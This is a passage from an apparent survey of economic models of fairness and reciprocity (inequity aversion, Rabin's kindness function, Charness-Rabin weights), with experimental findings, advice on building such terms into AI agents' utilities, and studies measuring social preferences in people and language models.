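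In *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences*, Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2004) replied that the result depended on who took part. When they repeated two of the games, students of other subjects chose the most equal option significantly more often than economics students. Engelmann and Strobel accept this in their survey but note that Charness and Rabin got results like theirs at Berkeley without economics students. They also describe ten similar games run by Kamas and Preston, in which 38 per cent of women but only 10 per cent of men chose consistently with inequity aversion. Gender seemed to account for most of the difference between fields of study in these games. For about three quarters of the participants who seemed inequity-averse, explaining their choices required a β above α in some games and below it in others, so no single pair of values described them.

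A more direct test of α removes the proposer from the ultimatum game. In his lectures *Social Preferences*, Matthew Rabin (2022) cites an experiment in which people chose between taking 200 while someone else got 800, and both getting nothing. Anyone with α above 1/3 should choose nothing for both, but nobody did. Similarly, in Fehr and Charness's review, α averages about 0.27 in dictator games and 0.73 in games where both sides make decisions. Someone with the lower value would accept an 8/2 split that someone with the higher value would reject. Much of what α measures in the ultimatum game is therefore probably a response to the proposer's behaviour, which no distributive term can represent.

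People's choices also depend on the range of options. In a 2008 experiment covered in Engelmann and Strobel's survey, Bardsley compared a dictator game with one that had the same starting amounts but only let the dictator take money from the other person. Under every formula above, a dictator who would give in the first game should take nothing in the second. But the share of people who gave in the first game was significantly larger than the share who took nothing in the second.

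### What counts as an equal share

These formulas also treat equal payoffs as fair, which is reasonable for strangers who receive money from an experimenter, but people who have worked for the money often disagree. Konow, in *Behavioral Economics and the Study of Social Preferences*, describes an experiment in which pairs of people earned money by preparing letters for mailing, and a third person, who was paid a fixed fee, divided the joint earnings. About four fifths of these third parties divided the money in exact proportion to the work when one partner had prepared more letters, but 87 per cent divided it equally when the earnings differed only because of arbitrary rates of pay.

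Fehr and Charness show how to build this in. The designer replaces the other person's payoff with fᵢ, the amount that i would fairly receive:

uᵢ = mᵢ − α × max(fᵢ − mᵢ, 0) − β × max(mᵢ − fᵢ, 0)

If two researchers split a bonus of 8 points and one did three quarters of the tidying, a rule of proportion sets f at 6 for that researcher and 2 for the colleague, while a rule of equality sets it at 4 for each. The formula doesn't determine which rule is right. When people contribute different amounts, the choice of rule may matter more than the exact values of α and β.

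### Choosing a form

The forms differ most when making payoffs equal lowers the total. Suppose someone can replace payoffs of 8 and 2 with x for each person. A cooperative person, who counts only the total, agrees if x is at least 5. Under the constant-elasticity form with w = 1/2 and ρ = −1, the person agrees if x is above 3.2. That form can never rank an equal split higher if it leaves both people with less than the poorer one already has, but inequity aversion can. If α is above 1/3, the person who has 2 prefers 0 for both to the original payoffs. The relative share gives the same result if k is large enough.

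For an agent's own utility, this is a strong reason to prefer the constant-elasticity form, or Fehr and Schmidt's formula with α set to 0, because few designers want an assistant that destroys value to narrow a gap in payoffs. To predict what a human partner will do, the agent still needs a model in which people sometimes reject an 8/2 split. An agent that never rejects an offer is also at a disadvantage, because self-interested proposers can safely offer it 8/2.

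Inequity aversion has less effect on sharing as the number of parties grows. If one person in a group of n has all the money, giving a unit to one of the others is worthwhile only if β is above (n − 1)/n, which is 1/2 for two people but 9/10 for ten. The evidence is mixed. In experiments by Stahl and Haruvy, described in Engelmann and Strobel's survey, the typical dictator stayed close to an equal division with up to 23 recipients, but each choice had only a small chance of counting. When the experimenters named the dictator in advance and there were five recipients, 83 per cent of dictators kept at least three quarters of the money.

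Competition can remove the effect of concern for fairness. In one market experiment, nine proposers made offers to a single responder, who could accept only the highest. Within about six rounds the responder was getting nearly everything. Fehr and Schmidt prove that their model predicts this for any values of α and β. No single proposer can prevent the inequality, so each prefers to have their own offer accepted. A fairness term may therefore not change the behavior of an agent that competes with others for the same task.

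Formulas that compare "me" with "others" are a poor fit for an agent that serves several people and has no payoff of its own. The designer can instead apply the constant-elasticity form to the users' payoffs alone. A moderate exponent is safer than the extreme one, which counts only the poorest user's payoff. In Cox and Sadiraj's four-person games, few people helped the poorest when doing so was expensive for the second poorest.

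The hardest case is when the payoffs have no common unit. Weiland (2007) observes that fairness guides people when they can easily compare how well each party has done. The formulas also need this comparison, which is why halving the unit of battery charge reversed the robot's decision in the previous section.

The product form (ρ → 0) is an exception, because doubling all of one party's payoffs multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same factor and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Suppose the robot has 10 units of charge, tidying uses 2, and the researcher gets 4 points if the robot tidies and 1 if it doesn't. With equal weights, the robot compares 8 × 4 = 32 with 10 × 1 = 10 and tidies. If charge is measured in units half as large, it compares 64 with 20 and still tidies. But the designer must still decide what level of payoff counts as zero. If the robot has to keep 7.5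 units in reserve and only the charge above that counts, it compares 0.5 × 4 = 2 with 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 and stays on its dock.

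## Adding reciprocity

Every formula in the previous section assigns a responder the same value for an 8/2 split, no matter how the proposer came to offer it. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, tested this assumption with four ultimatum games. The proposer could offer 8/2 in every game, and only the alternative changed. Each of 45 responders decided in advance how to answer each possible offer. Cox, Friedman and Gjerstad (2005), in *A Tractable Model of Reciprocity and Fairness*, report the counts of these responses.

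| Proposer's alternative to 8/2 | Proposers who offered 8/2 (of 45) | Responders who refused 8/2 (of 45) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 14 | 20 | 44% |
| 2/8 | 33 | 12 | 27% |
| None | 45 | 8 | 18% |
| 10/0 | 45 | 4 | 9% |

Responders refused 8/2 five times as often when the alternative was 5/5 as when it was 10/0. Someone who cares only about how the money is divided would treat 8/2 the same way in every row. The division itself still matters to some people, since eight responders refused 8/2 when the proposer had no alternative.

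A utility function needs a reciprocity term to explain the differences between the rows. This term depends on how kindly or unkindly the other party has acted or seems to be acting. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Blount in which responders accepted lower offers more often from a random device than from a person. But they also cite a study by Cox and Deck that hid each person's choices even from the experimenters. In that study, responders showed no significant tendency to punish proposers for choosing 8/2 over 5/5, so the motive to reciprocate may be weaker when nobody can see who acts on it.

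### Rabin's kindness function

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, measures kindness by comparing what one player gives another with what they could have given. The kindness of player i to player j is

fᵢ = (mⱼ − eⱼ) / (hⱼ − lⱼ)

Here mⱼ is what j gets, and hⱼ and lⱼ are the most and the least that i could have given j, assuming that j acts as i expects. The equitable payoff eⱼ is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs that j could get from i's efficient options, meaning those that no other option Pareto-dominates. If j gets the same whatever i does, fᵢ is 0.

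A proposer can offer 8/2 or 5/5 and expects the responder to accept either. The responder can get 2 or 5, and both outcomes are efficient, so the responder's equitable payoff is 3.5. Offering 8/2 has a kindness of (2 − 3.5)/(5 − 2) = −1/2, and offering 5/5 has a kindness of +1/2. A responder who faces 8/2 can give the proposer 8 by accepting or 0 by rejecting. Only acceptance is efficient, so the proposer's equitable payoff is 8. Accepting therefore has a kindness of 0, and rejecting has a kindness of (0 − 8)/8 = −1.

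Each player's utility combines their material payoff with both kindnesses:

uᵢ = mᵢ + fⱼ × (1 + fᵢ)

where fⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. If j is unkind, i gains by being unkind in return. For the responder, accepting 8/2 is worth 2 − 1/2 × (1 + 0) = 1.5 and rejecting it is worth 0 − 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0, so they accept. But if the amounts were a tenth as large, accepting would be worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and they would reject.

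Rabin intended this effect of scale, because people give up small sums to punish unkindness more readily than large ones. In one of his examples, a customer can refuse to pay a monopolist's price. If the trade yields a total gain of G, the seller can take a share of at most 2G/(1 + 2G), which is two thirds when G is 1 and 95 per cent when G is 10. Rabin doesn't say how many dollars make one unit, so the model predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

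If the responder would accept any offer, the kindness of 8/2 is −1/2 when the alternative is 5/5 or 2/8, 0 when there is no alternative, and +1/2 when the alternative is 10/0. This matches the order of the refusal rates in the table, except that responders refused 8/2 less often when the alternative was 2/8 than when it was 5/5. *A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) allows for this difference with a model in which people resent someone less for refusing to take the smaller share than for refusing to share equally.

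Kindness also depends on beliefs. Suppose the proposer expects the responder to reject 8/2. The choice is then between nothing for both and 5 for both, and only the latter is efficient. Offering 5/5 then has a kindness of 0, because it is merely prudent. To judge an offer of 5/5, the responder therefore needs a belief about how the proposer expected the responder to react to 8/2. In Rabin's fairness equilibrium, all such beliefs are correct and each player maximises utility given them.

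The two researchers in the laboratory can have two such equilibria. If each expects the other to tidy, tidying has a kindness of 1/2 and going home has a kindness of −1/2. Tidying is then worth 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 and going home is worth 4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 4.25, so going home is better, but tidying becomes better if each point is worth less than half a unit. If each expects the other to go home, going home is the best reply whatever each point is worth. By contrast, someone who puts a fixed weight above 1/4 on the colleague's payoff tidies whatever the colleague does.

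Players get no goodwill in this model for help they are forced to give, so a robot that can only tidy would get none. Rabin also proves, for a slightly smoothed kindness function, that every game has an equilibrium in which neither player is kind, so reciprocity can support cooperation but does not guarantee it.

### When one player moves first

In Rabin's model, players choose complete plans at the same time. If the proposer offers 5/5, a responder who planned to reject 8/2 never has to do so, and the model doesn't require that they would. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004), in *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, extend the theory to games in which players move in turn. As the game unfolds, players update their beliefs, which changes how kind they think each other is. In a sequential reciprocity equilibrium, the responder's answer to 8/2 must be the one they would prefer if they received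 that offer. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prove that such an equilibrium always exists. Jiang and Wu (2019) object that people don't always judge kindness by their latest beliefs.

*Sequential reciprocity in two-player, two-stage games* tested the theory by recording players' choices and asking for their beliefs. About 80 per cent of first movers made a choice that was best for them materially, best given their wish to reciprocate, or both. This is weak support for the theory, since a purely self-interested choice also counts as a success. Nearly all the other first movers were kinder than the theory predicts. Second movers behaved in line with the theory.

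### An emotional state in place of beliefs

Cox and colleagues do without beliefs about beliefs. In their model, a person's emotional state determines the weight g that they put on the other's payoff, and the other's actions change that state. A simple version is

uᵢ = mᵢ + g × mⱼ, with g = g₀ + a × (m\* − m₀)

where m\* is the most that i can still secure after j's move, m₀ is the payoff that i regards as neutral, a is the strength of i's reaction, and g₀ is i's attitude when j's move is neutral. A responder who receives an 8/2 offer can secure 2. Accepting is worth 2 + 8g, so they reject the offer if g is below −1/4. Unlike in a social value orientation, the same person's weight can be positive towards someone else.

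Cox and colleagues used the counts in the table above to estimate the neutral payoff at 2.5 when the alternative was 5/5, 1.9 when it was 2/8, 1.6 when there was none and 1.3 when it was 10/0. The predicted acceptance rates are almost exactly right, which is unsurprising because the model had eight adjustable numbers to fit eight rates.

A market experiment by Huck, Müller and Normann, which Cox and colleagues also analysed, gives stronger evidence. One firm chose how much to produce, and then a second firm did. The more the first produced, the less profit remained for the second. In 125 of 220 cases the second firm produced more than the amount that maximised its own profit, which also reduced the first firm's profit. It produced less than that amount in only 21 cases. When the first firm chose 8 units, the second could maximise its own profit and equalise the two profits by also choosing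 8. Inequity aversion predicts that it will do so, but 11 of 38 second firms produced more. Cox and colleagues estimated that second firms regarded about 5.7 units as neutral, which would make 8 seem greedy.

The neutral payoff also depends on how people got their roles. In ultimatum games over 10 units, Cox and colleagues estimated the neutral offer at 3.5 when chance assigned the roles, but at 0.4 when proposers had earned theirs in a quiz. Both figures are uncertain by about 1 unit. A designer therefore can't assume that the neutral payoff from one task applies to another.

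### Charness and Rabin's combined formula

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, combine distribution and reciprocity in one formula:

uᵢ = (1 − ρr − σs − θq) × mᵢ + (ρr + σs + θq) × mⱼ

- r is 1 if i is ahead of j, and otherwise 0.
- s is 1 if i is behind j, and otherwise 0.
- q is −1 if j has misbehaved, and otherwise 0.

ρ is the weight on j's payoff when i is ahead, σ is the weight when i is behind, and θ is the amount by which misbehaviour lowers either weight. With θ = 0, ρ = β and σ = −α, this is Fehr and Schmidt's formula. If ρ and σ are both positive and ρ is at least as large as σ, i always wants j's payoff to be higher, especially when j is behind. Charness and Rabin call these social-welfare preferences.

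Suppose σ = 0, so that a responder who is behind ignores the proposer's payoff unless the proposer misbehaves. If the proposer offers 8/2 when 5/5 was possible, q is −1 and accepting is worth

(1 + θ) × 2 − θ × 8 = 2 − 6θ

The responder rejects the offer if θ is above 1/3. If 8/2 was the only possible offer, q is 0 and accepting is worth 2, so the responder accepts. An inequity-averse responder with α above 1/3 and no reciprocity term values the split at 2 − 6α and rejects it in both cases.

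When 5/5 is possible, α and θ therefore have the same effect on the responder's answer to 8/2, so a researcher cannot distinguish them from rejections in that game, however many there are. The researcher has to keep the division constant and change the proposer's alternatives. For example, if σ = −0.2 and θ = 0.2, accepting 8/2 is worth 0.8 when it was the only offer and −0.4 when 5/5 was possible. A researcher who saw only the rejection in the second case and fitted Fehr and Schmidt's formula would estimate α to be above 1/3, and would wrongly expect the same person to reject 8/2 from a proposer who had no choice.

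The formula doesn't define misbehaviour, so the modeller has to decide, for instance, whether choosing 8/2 over 2/8 counts. It also has no reward for kindness, so it predicts that 8/2 will be no more acceptable when the alternative was 10/0 than when there was none.

### What their experiments found

Charness and Rabin ran 29 games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley. In many of the games, person B faced the same choice after different moves by person A, or after no move at all. In one set, B could choose 400 for each of them, or give up 25 so that A got 750 and B got 375. The table shows how many gave up the 25.

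| What A did first | Barcelona | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 50% |
| Turned down 725 to 800 for A and nothing for B | 38% | 39% |
| Turned down 550 for each | 7% | 18% |

When A had turned down a good equal split in the hope of getting more, most of B's generosity disappeared. Charness and Rabin call this concern withdrawal. But generosity by A did not make B more generous. Across all the games in which B could sacrifice to help A, B did so 44 per cent of the time when A had made no move, 36 per cent when A had helped B and 11 per cent when A had selfishly hurt B. Charness and Rabin suggest that people may feel less responsible for an outcome when someone else has taken part in the decision.

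Active punishment was rarer. B could choose either 800 for A and 200 for B, or nothing for both. When A had made no move, none of 36 people in B's role chose to leave both with nothing. After A had turned down an equal split of 500 or 750 each, 6 of 58 did (10 per cent), far below the 44 per cent in the experiment by Falk and colleagues. Charness and Rabin wonder whether their presentation obscured the ultimatum, but they note that similar designs have produced more rejections.

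Punishment was common when it was free and someone had to get the low payoff. In two three-person games, after A turned down 800 for everyone, a third player with a fixed payoff of 400 decided which of A and B would get 1,200 and which would get only 100 or 200. The third player gave A the low payoff in 83 per cent of cases.

Kindness did have an effect in one game. B got 400 in either case and chose whether A got 400 or 750. When A had made no move, 31 per cent of people chose 400 for A, but only 6 per cent did so after A had given up 750 to let B choose.

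Charness and Rabin's estimates for the average person are ρ = 0.42, σ = 0.02 and θ = 0.11. Their table lists θ as −0.111, which is the change in the weight. With these estimates, someone who is ahead would give up 1 unit if the other person gained at least 1.4, or at least 2.2 if the other had misbehaved. The estimate of σ is indistinguishable from zero.

With these values, accepting 200 when the other player gets 800 is worth about 147 after a selfish move, so the average person should accept. The estimates allow for error by assuming that people choose the better option more reliably when its advantage is larger. If accepting is worth u and refusing is worth 0, the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + e^(γu)), with γ estimated at 0.015. This gives 10 per cent, which matches the experiment. In the model, the refusals are therefore mistakes, although they may well come from a minority with a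 large θ. Charness and Rabin warn that their averages are a poor guide to how many people have each kind of preference.

### The paradox of trust

Positive reciprocity also raises a theoretical problem. Isoni and Sugden (2018), in *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory*, describe a game in which a sender can hold or send. If the sender holds, both players get 0. If the sender sends, the receiver can keep, which gives the sender −1 and the receiver 3, or return, which gives each player 1.

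Suppose both players know that the receiver will return. The sender is then choosing between 0 for both and 1 for both. Sending is the only efficient option, so its kindness in Rabin's model is 0. The receiver therefore has no kindness to repay and does better by keeping, which contradicts the assumption. So sending and returning can't be an equilibrium. Rabin noticed the problem in a similar example and suggested that people may have a separate wish to reward trust.

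The paradox also arises in Falk and Fischbacher's model, because an action that leads to equal payoffs is neither kind nor unkind. In Charness and Rabin's model, a good deed can't increase anyone's concern for the person who did it, so the receiver is no more likely to return anything than if the sender had made no move.

Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger avoid the paradox by changing the definition of an efficient strategy. They call a strategy inefficient only if another is at least as good for everyone whatever the other player does, and better for someone in at least one case. Holding therefore counts as efficient, because sending could leave the sender with −1. The receiver's equitable payoff is then halfway between 0 and 1, so sending is kind and the receiver may want to reciprocate.

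Isoni and Sugden object that this definition has odd results in other games. Suppose keeping gives the sender 0.5 and the receiver −0.5. The receiver will return out of self-interest and the sender risks nothing, but sending still counts as kind. If keeping instead gives both players 0.5, holding is no longer efficient and sending is no longer kind, although the only change is to an option the receiver has no reason to choose. In *Modelling Kindness*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2018) defend their approach but accept that Isoni and Sugden found a flaw, and slightly revise the definition to remove it.

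Isoni and Sugden also argue against crediting the sender for taking a risk. In their view, a sender who is certain of the receiver's response takes no risk, and one who would have sent even if they expected the receiver to keep is being generous, not trusting.

Their own solution is reciprocal cooperation, in which people do their part in a practice that benefits everyone involved, provided that the others do theirs. Expecting to gain from an act makes it less kind, but not less cooperative. For example, two people can each put 2 units into a fund that pays both of them 0.75 for every unit. If both contribute, each gains 1. Once the first has contributed, the second could gain 1.5 by contributing nothing, but contributes to do their part in the arrangement that is best for both. This is close to team reasoning. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2023), in *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of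 Mutual Benefit*, have since developed the idea for interactions that people enter by choice.

The model of Cox and colleagues also avoids the paradox, because kindness depends on what the sender made possible, not on what the sender expected. Sending raises the amount that the receiver can secure from 0 to 3, which counts as kind if the neutral payoff is below 3. But returning lowers the receiver's payoff by 2 and raises the sender's by 2, so the receiver returns only if g is above 1. The receiver would then have to care more about the sender's payoff than about their own, which reciprocal cooperation doesn't require.

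Evidence that people repay trust is mixed. Isoni and Sugden cite an experiment by McCabe, Rigdon and Smith in which people were more likely to return money after an act of trust than when they faced the same choice without one. Cox and Deck also found significant repayment in a trust game, but not when the experimenters couldn't see people's choices.

### What an agent has to record

To compute a reciprocity term, an agent needs both the payoffs and a record of what its partner could have done. The record should contain the options the partner had and knew about, and should separate deliberate actions from accidents. If a fire alarm forces a researcher to leave half the laboratory untidy, q should be 0, even though the table of material payoffs lists tidying as an option.

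The agent also needs a standard for misbehaviour or a neutral payoff, which may differ from task to task. If it uses Rabin's or Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model, it must estimate what its partner expected. A fair offer looks the same whether it comes from goodwill or from fear of rejection, so the agent may have to ask its partner or rely on the partner's past behaviour. Cox and colleagues' model is easier to implement because it uses only actions and payoffs.

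We may have to include third parties in the record to predict what people will do. In *Pay It Forward*, Chuan and Zhang (2024) found that altruism and what they call indirect reciprocity both motivated people who had received a gift from one stranger to give to another.

If two agents each wrongly record an accident as an insult, they may stop cooperating, and in Rabin's model mutual defection is then stable. A cautious designer can include concern withdrawal but leave out punishment. Charness and Rabin's fuller model has separate parameters for the two, and in the simple formula the designer can keep the weight on the partner's payoff from falling below zero. The agent then stops making sacrifices for a selfish partner but never gives up any of its own payoff to harm one.

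This agent would still accept every 8/2 offer. If the designer wants it to resist such offers, a reciprocity term is less wasteful than inequity aversion. With σ = 0 and θ above 1/3, the agent rejects 8/2 when its partner could have offered 5/5, but accepts it when 8/2 was the best offer the partner could make.

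## Measuring social preferences in people and in language models

Each choice a person makes rules out some possible values of the weights in these formulas, which can't be observed directly. For example, a responder who rejects 8/2 must have an α (the weight on being behind) above 1/3. If the same person accepts 7/3, which leaves them 4 units behind and is worth 3 − 4α, their α must also be below 3/4. An offer of 7.5/2.5, which is worth 2.5 − 5α, would then show whether their α is above or below 1/2.

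Neither choice gives any information about β, the loss for each unit of being ahead, because the responder is never ahead. To find β, a researcher can ask someone to choose between keeping 10 units while another person gets nothing, and a smaller, equal sum for both. Keeping 10 is worth 10 − 10β. Someone who prefers 6 each has β above 0.4, and someone who prefers keeping 10 to 5 each has β below 0.5.

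People may also reject offers in the ultimatum game because they resent the proposer, so many researchers prefer choices in which the other person has no say. Fehr and Charness describe one such method, Rudolf Kerschbamer's Equality Equivalence Test, in which people repeatedly choose between an equal division and an unequal one. Suppose the equal division gives 5 to each. Someone who prefers it to 5 for themselves and 8 for the other person has an α above 0. If they prefer 6 for themselves and 8 for the other to the equal division, their α is below 1/2. Someone who would accept 4.5 so that the other could have 8 has a negative α, meaning that they value the other's payoff even when they are behind. A second list of choices, in which the chooser is ahead, gives β in the same way. The signs of the two weights distinguish selfish, altruistic, inequality-averse and envious people. The usual psychological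 tests of social value orientation can't identify inequality aversion.

### Allowing for mistakes

People sometimes choose inconsistently. For example, no value of α fits a person who accepts 8/2 but rejects 7/3. Researchers therefore use a rule that allows for error, such as Charness and Rabin's, in which the probability of accepting an offer worth u is 1/(1 + e^(−γu)). A larger γ means fewer mistakes. Researchers judge a candidate value of α by its likelihood, which is the product of the probabilities of the person's actual choices under that value. The table shows this calculation for the responder above, with γ = 2.

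| Candidate α | Probability of rejecting 8/2 | Probability of accepting 7/3 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The middle value fits best, but two choices are no longer enough to rule out the other values. More choices would make the estimate more precise, and repeating the same choice would help to estimate γ.

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, point out that in games that last several rounds, a player who contributes little to a joint fund may care little about others, plan only one round ahead or give little weight to later benefits. Their method estimates all three together, along with a tendency to repeat the last action and a rate of random lapses. This makes the estimated weights less certain, but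 a researcher who leaves these factors out may mistake poor planning for selfishness.

### What people's weights look like

Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, collected 289 estimates of α or β from 40 articles. Giving more weight to more precise estimates, they put the average α at 0.47, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.30 to 0.64, and the average β at 0.33, with an interval from 0.27 to 0.40. A person with exactly these values would reject an 8/2 split, accept a 7/3 split and give nothing as a dictator.

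The individual estimates vary widely. Half of those for α are no higher than about 0.12, low enough for the responder to accept 8/2, and 57 of 145 are zero or negative. In 83 of the 140 pairs of estimates, β is at least as large as α, although Fehr and Schmidt assumed that nobody minds being ahead more than being behind. The averages also depend on the studies included. An earlier version of Nunnari and Pozzi's analysis had averages of 0.43 for α and 0.29 for β, while Fehr and Charness cite a version with one more article and an average α of 0.53. Correcting for possible publication bias lowers α to 0.34, which would make the average person almost indifferent between accepting and rejecting 8/2.

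The average for a group may also describe nobody in it. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2019) used a mixture model, which jointly estimates the weights of a few types of people and the share of each type. In one set of their estimates, which Nunnari and Pozzi reproduce, α is −0.16 for about 40 per cent of people, −0.07 for 47 per cent and 0.44 for 12 per cent. People in the two larger groups would give up a little for someone who already has more. Those in the smallest group would reject an 8/2 split even from a proposer who had no choice. The average α is −0.04, which is close to pure self-interest.

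Most of this research used students, who are unusual. Fehr and Charness compare five student samples with four surveys of broad populations in Denmark, Germany and the United States, all of which used the Equality Equivalence Test.

| Type | Share in student samples | Share in broad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 28–50% | 12–47% |
| Inequality-averse | 7–12% | 23–68% |
| Envious | 2–10% | 8–14% |
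| Selfish | 29–58% | 5–20% |

A designer who took weights from student experiments would therefore overestimate the public's selfishness and underestimate its dislike of inequality. Three Danish and Swiss surveys that used an algorithm to group people, instead of fixing the types in advance, also found more inequality-averse people than altruistic or selfish ones.

The weight a researcher measures also depends on what the researcher assumes people consider fair. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Cappelen and colleagues in which people invested money at a rate of return randomly set to either 2 or 4. One person in each pair then divided the pair's joint output. The researchers estimated that 44 per cent of people considered an equal division fair, 38 per cent a division in proportion to what each had invested, and 18 per cent a division in proportion to what each investment had produced.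 A lucky investor in the last group may keep most of the money and consider this fair, but will look selfish to a researcher who equates fairness with equality.

### Whether weights carry over to other games

Researchers disagree about whether a weight from one game predicts what the same person will do in another. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, cite research which found that people behaved consistently across cooperation games and across punishment games, and that this behaviour correlated with how they acted outside the laboratory. The distribution of types also seems fairly stable. When researchers tested a German panel in 2016 and again in 2018, the inequality-averse share went from 65 to 68 per cent and the selfish share from 5 to 8 per cent. But similar shares don't prove that individuals kept their type, since people may have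 switched in both directions.

The estimates, however, vary with the kind of game. The average α is much higher when both sides make decisions than when one person decides alone. Nunnari and Pozzi found that β, in contrast, is lower in games (0.11) than in one-sided choices (0.31). They suggest that people are less comfortable being ahead when they alone determine the outcome.

Some of this instability probably comes from the formula, since the estimate of α can also reflect a wish to punish unfair proposers. Adding a separate reciprocity term should help, but it won't explain the shift in β if Nunnari and Pozzi are right about the cause.

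Despite these problems, models of social preferences predict average behaviour well in many games, though they can still be wrong about individuals. Suppose that four in ten people reject an 8/2 split in one game, and four in ten refuse to contribute to a joint fund in another. Weights from the first game may correctly predict how many people refuse in the second, although different people refuse. This is good enough for an agent that deals with thousands of strangers. But an agent with one long-term partner needs to predict that person's behaviour, so it should treat weights from an earlier test as a first guess and revise them as the two work together.

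### Inferring motives from behaviour in groups

An agent can estimate its partner's social preferences by watching how the partner behaves. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. This is hard with one person and harder with several, because a single action can fit opposite motives. A cook who drops an onion into a shared pot may want to help a colleague finish a soup, to spoil the dish the colleague had planned, or to get the colleague to finish a soup that the cook will take credit for.

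Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each of n agents in a group the reward

Rᵢ = rᵢ + (λᵢ/(n − 1)) × Σ rₖ

Here rᵢ is the agent's intrinsic reward (what it wants for itself), the sum is over the other agents' intrinsic rewards, and λᵢ is the agent's level of altruism. An agent with λᵢ = 1 values the others' average welfare as much as its own. At λᵢ = 0 it ignores their welfare, and at λᵢ = −1 it wants to harm them as much as it wants to benefit itself.

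Suppose an action has a total value of 2 to the cook, and the colleague gains 1 from it. The cook may be indifferent to the colleague (λ = 0) and personally gain 2, altruistic (λ = 1) and personally gain 1, or hostile (λ = −1) and personally gain 3. Watching the same pair for longer doesn't show which is true if their gains are always in the same proportion. But if the cook works with a different colleague, who gains 3 from the same action, its total value to the cook is 2 if the cook is indifferent, 4 if altruistic and 0 if hostile.

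This example assumes that the observer knows what the colleagues gain, which an agent would normally have to infer as well. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can infer both if every agent appears in two groups and its companions behave differently enough in each. The observer can then determine the levels of altruism exactly and the intrinsic rewards up to a constant. Forming the groups takes only one more agent than the game needs, such as three cooks who work in pairs. The proof assumes that the observer sees each agent's exact choice probabilities and that these follow the noisy rule above, with each agent responding to the others. For real data, Villin and Dimitrakakis prefer a method that first estimates how each agent behaves and then looks for rewards that would make this behaviour nearly optimal.

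They tested the method in a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs. One wanted to deliver dishes, one to cook them and one to do both. With the same number of recordings, observing all three pairs instead of one reduced the error in the levels of altruism from 0.076 to 0.008 and the error in the intrinsic rewards from 0.225 to 0.016, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. The researchers then replaced one chef with a program that used the inferred rewards and could be set to any level of altruism. When the rewards were inferred from all three pairs, the program affected the remaining chef almost exactly as it would have with the true rewards. When they came from a competing method, raising the program's altruism didn't make the chef better off and sometimes made things worse. An agent that puts a large weight on its partner's welfare can thus do harm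 if it is wrong about what the partner wants.

The chefs were programs that fitted the model, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with people. The method assumes that everyone knows what the others want and is equally altruistic towards all of them. A cook who is generous to a considerate colleague and cold to a rude one has no single λ, so a reciprocity term would have to be added to describe that cook.

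### Language models in the same games

Researchers have given many of the same games to language models without training the models to play them. Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, each of four players either keeps a sum or pays it into a fund, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among all four.

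| Model | Share given as dictator | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperation in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In each pair, the reasoning model was less generous. The paired models also differ in other ways, but GPT-4o's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent when the researchers made it work through 15 steps. In repeated games without a stated end, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned only 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions.

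DeepSeek-V3 gave away half of the money in the dictator game but almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. A single set of weights can explain both results. In the laboratory example, a researcher with α = β = 1/2 does what they expect the colleague to do, whether that is tidying or going home. DeepSeek-V3's choices may therefore reflect inequality aversion combined with a low expectation that its partner would cooperate. To separate preferences from expectations, researchers have to measure expectations as well as choices. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, a 2026 paper on 20 language models, does this for the trust game, in which one player sends money and the other can return some of it. The expectations elicited from GPT-4.1 helped to predict how much it returned.

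*AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, by Chen, Hansen and Lu, estimates weights for GPT-4o. The model played ultimatum games, trust games and prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, with six sets of payoffs for each game, and stated what it expected others to do. Its β was 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people who had played the same games, and its α was 0.18, compared with 0.16 for people. A player with a β above 1/2 would split the money equally in the dictator game, as GPT-4o did in 99 per cent of Li and Shirado's trials. Chen and colleagues also estimated a "Kantian" weight, which measures how much a player cares about what would happen if everyone acted as they do. It was 0.10 for people and indistinguishable from zero for GPT-4o.

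But GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, and its choices were only weakly related to its stated expectations. This weakens the case for calling the fitted weight of 0.67 a preference. A researcher can fit a weight to any set of choices, including those of a program that always picks the option that sounds kind.

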